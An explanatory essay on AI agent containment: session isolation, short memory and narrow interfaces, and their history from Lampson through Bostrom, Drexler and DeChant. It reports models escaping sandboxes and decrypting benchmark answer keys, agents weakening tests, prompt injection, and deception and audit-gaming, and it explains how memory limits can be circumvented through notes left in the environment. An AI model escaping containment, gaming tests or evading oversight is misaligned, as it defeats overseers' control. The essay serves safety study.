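# Session isolation, short memory and narrow interfaces as limits on AI agents

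## What do session isolation, short memory and narrow interfaces limit?

Session isolation, short memory and narrow interfaces limit what an AI agent can do without changing the underlying model. Session isolation keeps one run of an agent from reading or influencing another. Short memory limits how much the agent can take into account at once or carry over from one run to the next. A narrow interface lets the agent interact with everything outside it only through a few fixed channels. AI companies use all three in ordinary products, mostly for routine security reasons. The idea is older than these products and used to be called "boxing" an AI.

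Session isolation, short memory and narrow interfaces are forms of containment, which limits the harm an agent can do by limiting what it can reach, whatever it intends. Containment also reduces the agent's usefulness, meaning the value of the tasks it can still complete. An agent that could reach nothing would be harmless but useless, so real products allow some access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a chat product that runs code in a sealed-off environment whose files are deleted when the session ends. Claude can do very little damage there, but the range of tasks it can complete is also small because it has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files.

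### The agent loop

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, adopt a one-line definition from the programmer Simon Willison: an agent built on a large language model "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model alone only turns text into more text. It cannot open a file or send an email. The software around it, called the harness, does those things. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent:

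1. The harness assembles a prompt: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the working environment, and the user's request.
2. The model takes in the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it.
4. The harness appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text, now longer, back to the model.
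5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

Codex resends the entire conversation at every step, and the model can use information from earlier steps only because it is in the prompt again. The prompt therefore keeps growing, but every model has a context window, which limits the total number of tokens (pieces of words) in the input and output of a single call. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls on one request and fill the window. When the window is nearly full, Codex compacts the conversation by replacing the full text with a much shorter substitute, then continues.

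The model never acts directly. It can affect the world only through step 3, where the harness can run the request or not. If the harness has no tool for sending email, the model can write a request to send one, but no email is sent. This makes the harness the natural place to put a limit.

One full run of the loop, from a fresh start to the point where the harness discards the working text, is a session.

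### Where the past can live

Something that happened yesterday can affect what an agent does today only if it left a trace in one of four places: the context window, files, the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or the outside world, which includes everything the agent has ever changed. Pirch and colleagues compare the context window to a computer's working memory and files to its disk.

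| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts | Which limits touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's skills, knowledge and tendencies | The same in every session | None |
| Context window | The text of the current session | Until the session ends or the harness compacts the text | Short memory shrinks it; session isolation keeps other sessions' text out; a narrow interface restricts what gets in |
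| External memory | Notes, files, databases, logs | Until someone deletes it | Short memory bans carrying it over; session isolation bans sharing it; a narrow interface may leave out the tools for using it |
| Outside world | Altered code, sent messages, running services | Indefinitely | A narrow interface restricts what the agent can see and change; session isolation applies only if each session works on its own copy |

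The top row matters because every session starts from the same weights. If a model tends to cut a certain corner, wiping its notes after one session won't remove that tendency in the next. Information can also move between the other places. Pirch and colleagues point out that when an agent updates its memory, temporary material such as a tool's output can end up in permanent storage and can influence the agent from then on.

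### Telling the limits apart

Session isolation and short memory overlap, but they are different limits. Strict isolation rules out memory that carries over between sessions, because one session could influence another through a shared notebook. Sessions can have short memories without being isolated, though. Ten sessions with tiny context windows and no notebook are not isolated if they can message each other while they run. An isolated session can also have a long memory if it has an enormous context window and runs for weeks.

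A second mistake is to confuse the model's context window with the memory of the whole system. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* observes that even a million-token window fills up, and that performance degrades well before it is full. Companies treat this forgetting as a defect and work to repair it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic as saying the "core challenge" is that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps a permanent log of events outside the context window, and the harness can fetch any part of it when the model needs it. (Anthropic calls this log the "session", a different use of the word from the one here.) SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reports on a feature that lets agents review past work and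 store useful memories for later tasks. A small window therefore limits a system only if someone also limits what the harness can save and bring back. How far an agent can get by working from notes is a separate question.

How narrow an interface is depends on the range of effects its tools allow, not on the number of tools. A command line, for example, is a single tool, but an agent can use it to do nearly anything the computer can do. Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend that agents write files, use the network and handle passwords through narrow, specific channels instead of unrestricted commands. Claude Code, an Anthropic programming product, has a sandbox of roughly this kind. The agent can read files but can write only inside its workspace, and it has no network access by default.

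### What these limits are not

Refusal training makes a model more likely to decline harmful requests. Training can also make it less likely to follow instructions that an outsider has planted. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attackers succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.7 model in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in around 5–6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. But the company's engineers also stress that such defences make harmful actions less likely without removing the agent's ability to take them.

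Human approval leaves an action available to the agent but requires a person to agree first. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide to Codex, calls sandboxing and approvals "different controls": the sandbox sets the technical boundary, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. Approval is a weaker check when people get used to saying yes, as they tend to do. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of the requests they saw.

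Monitoring records or inspects what the agent does. OpenAI keeps logs of Codex's activity for later audit, according to *Running Codex safely*, which can help find harm that has already happened. Some monitors also block actions immediately. Anthropic has an automatic one that catches roughly 83% of the actions in which Claude Code oversteps its task.

Training, approval and monitoring all depend on a person or system telling good actions from bad ones. Withholding a tool doesn't depend on this judgement, because the agent can't use the tool for any purpose. As long as the software enforcing it works, this limit can hold against a cleverly disguised request, but it also gets in the way of honest work. In their survey of the field, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) see a trend in recent designs towards building boundaries into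 the structure of the system instead of relying on instructions in the prompt. Those instructions are text in the context window, and later text can override them.

### A month of software maintenance

A company might have a web shop and twenty internal programs, all of which depend on several hundred software packages that outsiders write and regularly update. Some updates fix security holes, and others break things. The company might ask an agent to keep everything up to date for a month.

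With no limits, one agent works on this for the whole month. It has a command line on every server, the necessary passwords, access to the open internet and a notebook. With this access, it could delete the customer database at any time. On day 3, a new version of a date-handling package breaks the invoicing program. The agent finds the cause, repairs the program and makes a note. When the package changes again on day 17, the agent looks up its note and makes the repair in ten minutes.

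If session isolation is the only limit added, each update gets its own session, which can't see the others but still has the passwords and internet access. If someone has planted instructions in one package's release notes, only the sessions that read those notes are exposed to them, though a single session with administrator access can do a lot of damage in an hour. The session on day 17 has no note from day 3, but it can see the repaired code because the code is part of the outside world. Two sessions may also pick incompatible versions of a shared package, and neither can notice the conflict.

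With short memory alone, the agent has a small context window and the harness deletes all notes every evening, but sessions running on the same day can message each other and keep their full access. Big repairs go badly because a long error log no longer fits in the window. The agent also can't keep notes from day to day for a plan that takes a month. Planted instructions could spread to every running session by midday, but the harness would delete them from the notes that evening.

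When a narrow interface is the only limit, a single agent keeps its notebook for the whole month but has just four tools, which let it look up package versions, read release notes, propose a change to the code, and run the tests on a copy. It can't log in to a live server, open a customer record or send data to an address of its choosing. The repair on day 17 is quick again, but when a program passes its tests and then fails on the live servers, the agent can't inspect them. Planted instructions may stay in its notebook for weeks, but they can only have an effect through a change the agent proposes. That is still a risk, because the company will run the changes it accepts.

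With all the limits applied at once, each update gets a fresh session with a small context window, no notes and the four tools. The session proposes a change, tests it and ends. A single session seems unlikely to do much harm unless somebody accepts a bad proposal. But a person or another program now has to track which updates are done, choose their order, spot the ones that clash and decide which proposals to accept. If a program with a long memory and wide access does this, the company has the original problem again with that program.

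### Three sources of harm

How much these limits protect against harm depends on the source of the harm. The simplest source is an honest mistake, such as an agent misreading an error message and deleting the wrong folder. Such a mistake can be serious, but the agent isn't looking for a way around the limits, so denying it access to the folder is enough to prevent the deletion.

In a prompt injection, an outside adversary hides instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Jing and colleagues describe the basic failure as the agent treating content returned by a tool as a trusted instruction. The agent loop makes this easy, because step 4 puts every result into the same text as everything else. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all of them mixed trusted and untrusted material in one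 context. The adversary can study the system and try many times, but an attack still has to get in through something the agent reads and do its damage through something the agent can reach.

The remaining source is a model that pursues something nobody asked for, which need not involve malice. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and have worked out which benchmark they were running on and decrypted its answer key. The maintenance agent, told to get all the tests to pass, might weaken the tests. A model with aims of its own might keep a spare login. In these cases the model itself looks for a way around the limit, using all its skill, and it can start looking again in every session because the weights are the same.

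Anthropic puts misuse by the user in its own category and groups misreadings and unrequested workarounds together as "model misbehavior". This section separates misreadings from workarounds because Anthropic has observed that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected routes around restrictions. Evidence that a limit stops mistakes is therefore weak evidence that it will stop a capable model looking for a way past it.

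Assessing each limit means asking which of these sources it is effective against, whether it will remain effective as models improve, and how much useful work it prevents. The maintenance example also raises the harder question of whether such limits can resolve the conflict between usefulness and containment at all, or only leave it for whoever maintains the list to resolve.

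## Why were these limits expected to make AI safer?

The case for these limits began in computer security. By the early 1970s many people shared large computers and ran programs that strangers had written, so engineers had to work out how to use a program without trusting it. Writers on AI later considered the same problem for programs that might be more intelligent than the people running them.

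### Running a program without trusting it

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives data to a service program that somebody else owns. For example, a company might calculate its payroll with a rented tax program, which needs to see everyone's salary. If the program gets the tax wrong, the company can show the error and ask for its money back, but it will probably never find out if the program secretly passes the salaries to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

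He listed the ways the program could leak the salaries to its owner. It could keep them in memory until the owner next used it, save them in a file the owner can open, or send them in a message. It could even encode them in the bill, because the owner has to see a copy.

Lampson's rules against leaks contain early versions of all three limits. A confined program must be "memoryless", keeping nothing between calls. A rule he called total isolation also forbids it to call any other program. That would prevent leaks, but Lampson thought it impractical, since even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. He therefore allowed calls to programs that are trusted or themselves confined, and he let the customer determine what goes into any remaining channel. For example, the customer would calculate the bill from published prices, and the service could accept it or refuse the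 job.

Lampson pointed out that confinement is a constraint on how a program runs rather than a property of the program, so the customer doesn't need to know whether the program is honest. But the customer must still know every way the program could leak information, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Their example is the military "need-to-know" rule. An airline booking system described earlier in the paper also fits the principle. Reservation agents can make or cancel a booking for a passenger they name, but can't print the full passenger list. A police request for the list has to go to a manager.

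Least privilege reduces the damage an accident can do and leaves fewer programs to check afterward. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended starting from no access and adding permissions one at a time. A mistake in such a system usually causes a refusal, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions can allow unwanted access for years. The maintenance agent with four tools follows this advice.

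But under least privilege, the privileges an agent gets depend on its job. An agent that updates one package needs very few, while one that runs all the company's servers for a month needs a great many and is allowed to have them.

### Bostrom's capability control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), asked how a developer could control an AI far more intelligent than any human. Good behaviour in tests wouldn't settle the matter, because a hostile AI would also behave well while it was weak and under observation. The developer could try to shape what the AI wants, which Bostrom called motivation selection, or limit what it can do, which he called capability control. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, goes through four kinds of capability control:

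- Boxing cuts the AI's contact with the outside world to a minimum.
- Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation is in its interest.
- Stunting reduces the AI's abilities or the information it receives. It can have less memory, for example, or run more slowly.
- Tripwires test the AI without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some boundary.

A narrow interface is a form of boxing, and short memory is a form of stunting. Session isolation is partly both, since it cuts an agent off from other sessions and the information they hold. Bostrom wanted controls in place before an AI became superintelligent because it might be impossible to constrain afterwards, according to a summary of his argument by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

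Bostrom thought it would be hard to stunt an AI by the right amount. An AI with too little memory, speed or information is useless, but one with a little more may be able to improve itself until nobody can control it. Withholding information is also less reliable than it looks, because a strong AI may infer a lot from the little it has.

One participant in the reading group was more optimistic, arguing that a developer can limit each ability separately. For example, an AI that knows nothing about computers could still make a good household robot. Another replied that the ability to understand structured programs is probably part of general intelligence, so a developer couldn't remove it and keep the rest. Careful adjustment can resolve the dilemma only if dangerous abilities can be separated from useful ones.

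The guide also raises the concern that a limited AI may lose out to an unlimited one built by someone less careful. On this view, capability control gives people more time to find better solutions, much as slowing down research would.

### Human limits as a safe level

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) tried to set the right limits on an AI's abilities by copying human ones. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks.) They reasoned that an AI no cleverer than an average person couldn't persuade its supervisors to remove its restrictions.

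"Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity" estimates that the human brain stores at most 10¹⁵ bits and recommends giving an AI far less. It considers anything above about 10 Gb unsafe because the AI could then keep nearly all of English Wikipedia permanently at hand. For working memory, it starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind, and suggests room for two or three pointers to items in long-term storage.

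They also wanted the AI to take longer over harder choices, following Hick's law, a finding about human reaction times. If *H* is the entropy of the options, a measure of how uncertain the choice is, the time taken is

*T* = *a* + *b* × *H*

where *a* and *b* are constants. With *n* equally likely options, *H* is log₂ *n*, so each doubling of the number of options adds the same delay.

Some of the proposed limits were human failings, built in on purpose. For example, Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggested giving AI the planning fallacy, people's habit of making over-optimistic plans, so that any takeover it planned would fail. The same bias would presumably also make it fail at useful tasks such as planning a software project, which is another instance of Bostrom's dilemma.

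The two also acknowledged that an AI on slow hardware might still think better than humans do, or buy extra computing power online. They weren't sure that a system with so many restrictions could be generally intelligent. The storage cap also depends on the other limits, because an agent that can browse the web doesn't need its own copy of Wikipedia.

### An AI that only answers questions

A few years before Bostrom's book, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom worked out a detailed version of boxing. Their "oracle" is an AI that can act only by answering questions in text. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to their longer paper *Thinking Inside the Box*, argues that an oracle is safer than an AI free to act, though still not safe. An oracle is also easier to specify, because political and religious groups that would disagree about what an AI acting on its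 own should value could all agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately.

The remaining danger is that an AI could persuade someone to let it out. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in five role-plays, and in three he talked the other player into releasing him, even though the player stood to gain $10 by refusing. Five games with small stakes can't establish how often this would work, but they make it hard to assume a channel is safe just because it carries only text.

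One remedy is to narrow the channel further, so that the oracle can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each answer then carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of information. Twenty answers carry at most about 32 bits, roughly as much as four typed characters, so the oracle has very little room to make a persuasive argument. If the oracle may instead give a probability to three significant figures, each answer can take around a thousand values and carry about 10 bits. Users would need fewer follow-up questions, but the oracle would have more room to pass on a hidden message. Even a one-word answer can do harm if it is false or if people act on it unwisely.

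Armstrong and his colleagues also proposed resetting the oracle after each run to prevent it from forming some kinds of long-term plans. They were less hopeful about restricting the oracle's inputs, because a superintelligent oracle could deduce a great deal from the questions alone, and its users couldn't know how much they had revealed.

In the paper, session isolation is a way to detect lies. Users ask several oracles the same question and don't let them communicate. A lie goes undetected only if every oracle happens to choose the same one, so telling the truth may be the only way for them to agree. The argument assumes the oracles are quite different from each other, and it is strongest if they have different motives and don't know one another's.

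### Drexler's specialists

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, combined session isolation, short memory and a narrow interface in one design. He assumed a situation in which AI systems can already build better AI systems, nobody can tell what is inside them, and commercial pressure ensures that people will use them before anyone has fully solved the safety problem.

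His starting point was that the ability to learn is separable from knowledge. An infant can learn any language without knowing a word of one beforehand. The design has four steps:

1. Distil. The developers have the AI rewrite itself as the smallest system that can still learn in general. Drexler writes this as Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI. The first term in the brackets is the system that does the rewriting, the second is the system it rewrites, and the third is the test of success. MDL stands for minimum description length, so the best result is the one with the shortest description that still passes the learning tests.
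2. Meter. They teach copies of this nearly empty learner one specialty each, from material that they have checked. One copy might learn the physics of high-speed aircraft and nothing about politics or human language.
3. Restart. They save a trained copy as a checkpoint and begin every task from it, so nothing the system picks up during one task carries over to the next.
4. Fix the interface. Tasks go in and results come out only in the formats of the specialty, such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications.

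Distillation and metering work because intelligence can't replace certain kinds of information. Reasoning alone can't produce the vocabulary of Chinese, and a plan to manipulate particular people requires facts about those people. An engineering problem may contain clues about the outside world, but the restart prevents the system from accumulating them from one problem to the next. Drexler thought developers might want restarts anyway, because a system that always begins in the same state behaves more consistently and is easier to debug.

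A narrow specialist can solve only part of a problem, so Drexler proposed combining many of them. In his example, an engineer describes what she needs to a "chat-and-sketch-bot". Another component turns the conversation into a physical specification, which is all the design generators receive. Evaluators test the resulting designs in simulation, and an explainer translates the results for the engineer. The system also has to remember its discoveries to be much use, so a curator gives it a memory limited to designs, saving good ones in a catalogue for the generators to consult.

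Drexler wrote that his techniques "cannot ensure safety" by themselves. Safe components can form a dangerous whole. It may also be hard to judge what a specialized AI could infer from its training, and the means-ends reasoning used in circuit design also applies to strategic planning. He also assumed that developers could start from an early version that wasn't yet working against them. In 2019 he broadened the approach into a model of AI as a collection of bounded services.

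Today's language models are nearly the opposite of his empty learner, because developers train them on a huge range of human writing before giving them any particular job. His third and fourth steps clearly correspond to fresh sessions and restricted tools. But without the first two, a restart returns the agent to a state that already contains plenty of knowledge about people, computers and the outside world.

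### DeChant on what agents should remember

Developers may still be able to keep an agent's own history from it, even if they can no longer keep general knowledge from it. An agent with internet access can look up most things that were missing from its training, but it can't look up its own past actions because nobody publishes a record of them. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, called memories of such actions the easiest kind of information to withhold selectively.

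Episodic memory is memory of events a person took part in. Remembering a trip to Paris is episodic, while knowing that Paris is the capital of France is not. An AI agent's episodic memory would be a record of what it did or witnessed, when and where. DeChant saw four risks in giving agents this ability.

Limits on memory were expected to make sustained deception harder. An agent can flatly deny something without any memory, but to deceive people over several weeks it has to keep track of what it did and what it told them. DeChant cites an experiment in which researchers put GPT-4 under pressure to act illegally in a simulation. The model engaged in strategic deception about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for writing down its reasoning. This is weak evidence about memory between sessions, because the scratchpad also gave the model space to think, which may account for some or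 all of the difference.

Memory could also improve an agent's situational awareness, its understanding of its own circumstances. An agent that remembers earlier safety audits might notice when they tend to happen or what they contain, and behave well only during audits. Without those memories, it would have to recognise each audit from the information available at the time.

DeChant's other two risks don't require an agent with bad intentions. An agent may remember private matters and reveal them to a company or a government. It may also draw the wrong lesson from experience. A household robot that once saw its owner fetch sugar from the neighbour's flat might walk in without asking the next time it bakes, because it didn't understand that the owner had asked permission. Nobody can foresee which memories an agent will collect after release, let alone how it will combine them. DeChant compares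 recalled episodes to the examples in a user's prompt, which can override a model's safety training when there are enough of them.

He also expected memory to have safety benefits. People can't watch everything an agent does, so they may have to rely on its record of events. The same record could help explain why the agent acted as it did, or let a government check that a system with military uses was doing only peaceful work. If agents plan by reusing past episodes, users could steer them by adding good examples and deleting bad ones.

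DeChant proposed safeguards for agents' memory rather than a ban on it. He wanted memories that people can interpret, that users can add or delete, and that are separable from the rest of the system. He also wanted to prevent the agent from editing its own memories, partly so that it couldn't improve its reported performance by altering the record of what it did.

Some of the conflict between the risks and benefits DeChant describes disappears if the agent and its overseers have different access to the agent's history. The harness can keep a complete log for the overseers and show the agent none of it, so that only the agent has a short memory. However, this loses the benefits that come from the agent using its own past. DeChant notes that people draw on episodic memory to plan, solve problems and learn, and an agent can't do this with a log it can't see. Memory was still rare in agents when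 he wrote, but companies have since begun to sell it as a feature for these purposes.

### The premises behind the case

These proposals assume that an AI needs memory to carry out plans, communication to coordinate, and a way to affect outside systems to cause harm. If these assumptions hold, a developer can prevent harm by removing something it requires, whatever the AI wants.

A long plan almost certainly needs some record of its progress, but the limits work only if the developer can erase that record. An agent may be able to see its progress in the work itself, as the maintenance agent could see the repaired code on day 17. It may also need no record of its intentions if it arrives at the same plan in every session. DeChant's evidence that memory matters for planning comes largely from people, including patients with brain damage who could imagine the future only in sparse, disconnected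 scenes. An agent without notes is less impaired than those patients, since it can still plan within its context window. Whether wiping its memory would also shorten its aims is a separate question.

The premise about communication is strong when two sessions need to exchange a password or agree on a date, but weaker when they only need to do the same thing. Armstrong and his colleagues relied on oracles that differ from each other, but sessions of one model have identical weights. They might give the same false answer to the same question without communicating.

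Withholding a tool from an agent prevents only the harm it could do directly with that tool. Every useful agent produces output that a person or program will use, such as an oracle's answer or a maintenance agent's code. Unless somebody checks that output well enough to catch what is wrong with it, the agent can indirectly affect anything that person or program can.

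## Does short memory stop a capable system from finishing long tasks?

Short memory reliably stops a system from finishing a long task only if the system also has nowhere to save notes. If it can save notes, a small context window makes the task slower and more likely to fail, but failure becomes less likely as the system gets better at choosing what to write down. The theory dates to the 1990s, when researchers studied simple agents that could see only part of their surroundings.

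### Two identical rooms

These researchers worked on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. An agent with a memoryless policy chooses based only on what it can see at that moment, so it can't distinguish between situations that look the same.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proved that this can be arbitrarily costly even when there are only two situations. Their example works like a robot moving between two identical rooms, each with a red and a blue button. In the first room, red pays the robot £10 and sends it to the second room, while blue costs £10 and leaves it where it is. In the second room the colours are swapped. If the robot starts in the first room and presses 100 buttons, its total depends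 on what it knows or remembers:

- A robot that always knows which room it is in earns £1,000.
- A memoryless robot that always presses red wins once and then loses 99 times, for an overall loss of £980.
- A memoryless robot that picks at random breaks even on average.
- A robot that remembers its last press and alternates earns £1,000, or £980 if it starts with the wrong button.

Alternating takes a single bit of memory. Without that bit the possible loss has no upper limit, because it grows with the stakes. Suppose the right button pays *R*, the wrong one costs *R*, and each step counts only γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is between 0 and 1. The best memoryless policy that doesn't use randomness then falls short of the ideal by

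2γ*R* / (1 − γ)

Even finding the best memoryless policy can be impractical. Michael Littman showed in 1994 that the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly as problems get larger. The best memoryless policy may also perform very poorly. Kaelbling (1996), in *State-Free Deterministic Policies*, described an agent that is trying to get from an office to a printer and often ends up in one of two stretches of hall that look alike but require different moves. Any memoryless policy without randomness makes the same move in both, so it is wrong in one of them, and the agent takes an infinite number of steps on average to reach the printer.

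But these are worst cases. In *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, Loch and Singh (1998) found that some standard problems need almost no memory. In one maze, the agent saw only the eight squares around it. Its memoryless policy took 416 steps in total to reach the goal from all 46 starting squares, compared with 404 for an agent that always knew its position.

A smaller maze was much harder without memory, because the agent could sense only whether there were walls to its left and right. The best memoryless policy earned an average reward of 0.024 per step. Remembering one previous observation raised this to 0.1124, and remembering a second added nothing. The amount of memory a task requires therefore depends on how much the agent can tell from its present surroundings, as well as on the task's length. A well-organised software project with good tests is probably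 closer to the first maze, since a newcomer can see much of what is finished and broken.

### Giving the agent somewhere to write

In *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave an agent with a memoryless policy a few bits that it could set and clear. At each step the agent saw these bits along with its surroundings, so it could use them to store information for later steps. With enough bits, the best memoryless policy makes the agent behave optimally.

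In one of their test problems, a cart drives along a track of five locations, picks up a load at one end and returns it to the other. The cart can't see whether it is loaded. In the middle of the track, it sees the same thing in both directions but must go right on the way out and left on the way back. One bit of memory is enough to tell the two situations apart. They ran each learning algorithm 50 times, for 1,000 trials each, and most runs settled on the optimal trip of nine steps.

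Peshkin and colleagues called this approach stigmergy, a term for the way the results of an insect's work prompt further work. People do the same when they leave a book by the door to remind themselves to take it. A rule against notebooks wouldn't cover that book. Similarly, an AI agent that isn't allowed to keep notes may still be able to leave itself reminders if it can change anything its later sessions will see.

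Giving an agent a memory to write to is easier than getting it to learn what to write. The number of possible contents doubles with each bit, so an agent with *L* bits of memory must learn to use 2^*L* of them. *The act of remembering* (2020) reported the first version of this approach that worked well in practice. Its agents learned what to do and what to record at the same time, and they outperformed agents that used an LSTM, a neural network with its own internal memory.

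Language models have a similar limit, and a store removes it in a similar way. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) pointed out that a deterministic model reading text of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine that has a fixed number of possible states and so can't perform some computations. He connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a memory it could read and write, without changing the model's weights. The combination exactly simulated a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can run any algorithm given enough time and storage.

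A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), argued that Schuurmans's result was weakened by its reliance on extra software to interpret what passed between the model and its memory. It also concluded that a model can be universal through ordinary text generation, without added memory, because each token it produces becomes part of the text it works from next. If that is right, a developer who removes an agent's external memory also has to consider whether the agent's own output can serve as memory.

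These proofs concern what is possible in principle, with unlimited time and no mistakes. The finite limit is also less restrictive than it sounds, since an 8,000-token window can hold 10^40,000 different texts if the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. In practice, how often the agent loses something it needs matters more.

### How much does a handoff lose?

An agent might have to read 1,000,000 tokens of documents with a context window of 8,000 tokens. This is much smaller than the windows of current models, which Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, put at 200,000 tokens, with the largest at perhaps a million. If each session uses 1,000 tokens to read the previous session's note and write a new one, 7,000 are left for the documents, so the work takes 143 sessions and 142 handoffs.

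If each handoff independently has a probability *p* of losing a vital fact, the task survives *h* handoffs with probability

*P* = (1 − *p*)^*h*

With a 1% chance of loss at each handoff, the task succeeds about 24% of the time. If the agent is ten times more careful and loses a vital fact at only 0.1% of handoffs, it succeeds about 87% of the time. The same calculation for other windows, with 1,000 tokens always set aside for notes, gives these chances of success:

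| Window (tokens) | Handoffs | 1% loss per handoff | 0.1% loss | 0.01% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 999 | Under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 4,000 | 333 | 4% | 72% | 97% |
| 8,000 | 142 | 24% | 87% | 99% |
| 64,000 | 15 | 86% | 99% | Over 99% |

A small window hinders a careful agent much less than a careless one, so a developer who relies on a small window has to keep shrinking it as models improve. To hold the agent with a 0.1% loss rate to the same 24% chance, a developer would have to cut its window from 8,000 tokens to about 1,700. At a loss rate of 0.01%, the window would have to be about 1,070 tokens, which would leave room to read only a few sentences per session and make the agent of little use for anything else.

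The formula makes two assumptions that are unlikely to hold exactly. It treats every loss as permanent, but if the documents are still available, a later session may notice the gap and look the fact up again. It also treats the handoffs as independent, although every session uses the same weights. If one session doesn't recognise a kind of fact as important, the others will probably miss it too, so having a second session check the notes is less useful.

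### Working in shifts

Short memory has been an obstacle for engineers who want agents to finish long tasks. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares it to a software project staffed in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. Even Opus 4.5, then a leading programming model, failed to build a production-quality copy of Anthropic's chat website when it had only a brief request and automatic compaction.

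Anthropic saw two main patterns of failure. Early in a project, the agent would try to build everything at once and run out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later, the agent would start a new session, see that a lot of work was finished, and declare the whole project complete.

The remedy was mostly better record-keeping. In the first session, the agent expanded the request into a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing, and created a progress file and a script for starting the website. Each later session followed a routine:

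1. Check which folder it is working in.
2. Read the progress file and the recent history of code changes.
3. Read the feature list and choose the most important unfinished item.
4. Start the website and check that the basic functions still work.
5. Build and test that one feature.
6. Save the code with a description of the change and update the progress file.

The engineers also had to keep the agent from damaging the notes. They told it to change only each feature's pass-or-fail status, and warned it strongly against deleting or editing tests. They stored the feature list as structured data because the model was less likely to overwrite that inappropriately than plain text. The agent tended to mark features as finished without testing them properly, but did much better once it had tools for clicking through the website as a user would.

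Anthropic gave no completion rates and had worked on only one kind of project, so its account can't supply a realistic value for *p*. The account does show which failures better notes can address. It also shows that the next session could learn about the project from the code, its change history and the start-up script, as well as from the progress file.

In later experiments, Anthropic compared compaction with a context reset, which clears the context window and starts a fresh agent with a handoff note. An earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, tended to wrap up its work too soon when it seemed to be nearing its context limit. Resets fixed this problem after compaction had failed to, so erasing the agent's short-term memory improved its work on long tasks, provided that it had a good note to start from.

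Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, and the engineers dropped the resets, which Anthropic later called "dead weight". With Opus 4.6 they also stopped dividing the work into short stages. That model worked coherently for over two hours on a browser-based music-production program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The program had a working mixer and arrangement view, but a separate checking agent found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record.

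Newer models in these experiments needed less help to stay on task, but Anthropic didn't test them with a deliberately tiny context window. The results are better evidence that notes can keep a project going across many sessions than that a newer model would lose fewer facts at each handoff.

### Small windows by design

Some researchers deliberately restrict the window because it makes long tasks easier or reduces the computation they need. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) introduced Delethink, a training method for models that reason at length before answering. Normally a model keeps all its earlier reasoning in the window, and the computation required for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to each other, grows with the square of the length. Delethink divides the reasoning into chunks of at most *C* tokens. When a chunk is full, the harness clears the window and starts the next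 chunk with the question and a short carryover of *m* tokens. It also adds the first 100 tokens of the model's reasoning to the question, so these stay in the window throughout.

If the harness allows *n* chunks, the model can reason for up to

*C* + (*n* − 1)(*C* − *m*)

tokens. For example, with chunks of 8,000 tokens and a carryover of 4,000, a model could produce 96,000 tokens of reasoning in 23 chunks without ever having more than about 8,000 in view. Doubling the amount of reasoning then roughly doubles the cost of attention instead of quadrupling it.

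Training rewards the model according to the result, so it favors putting whatever the model will need into the carryover, just as the cart had to learn what to store in its one bit. *The Markovian Thinker* concludes that a model can continue to reason effectively with a constant number of tokens in view. This makes a small window less reliable as a safety limit, because developers can train down the loss rate *p* and have a commercial reason to do so.

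*Recursive Language Models* (2025) deals with long inputs instead of long reasoning. The harness stores the user's entire prompt as a variable in a programming environment, outside the model's context window. The model writes short programs to search the text, extract passages or pass them to new model calls, and the environment stores the results as more variables. The prompt can be any length because the model never has to read it all at once.

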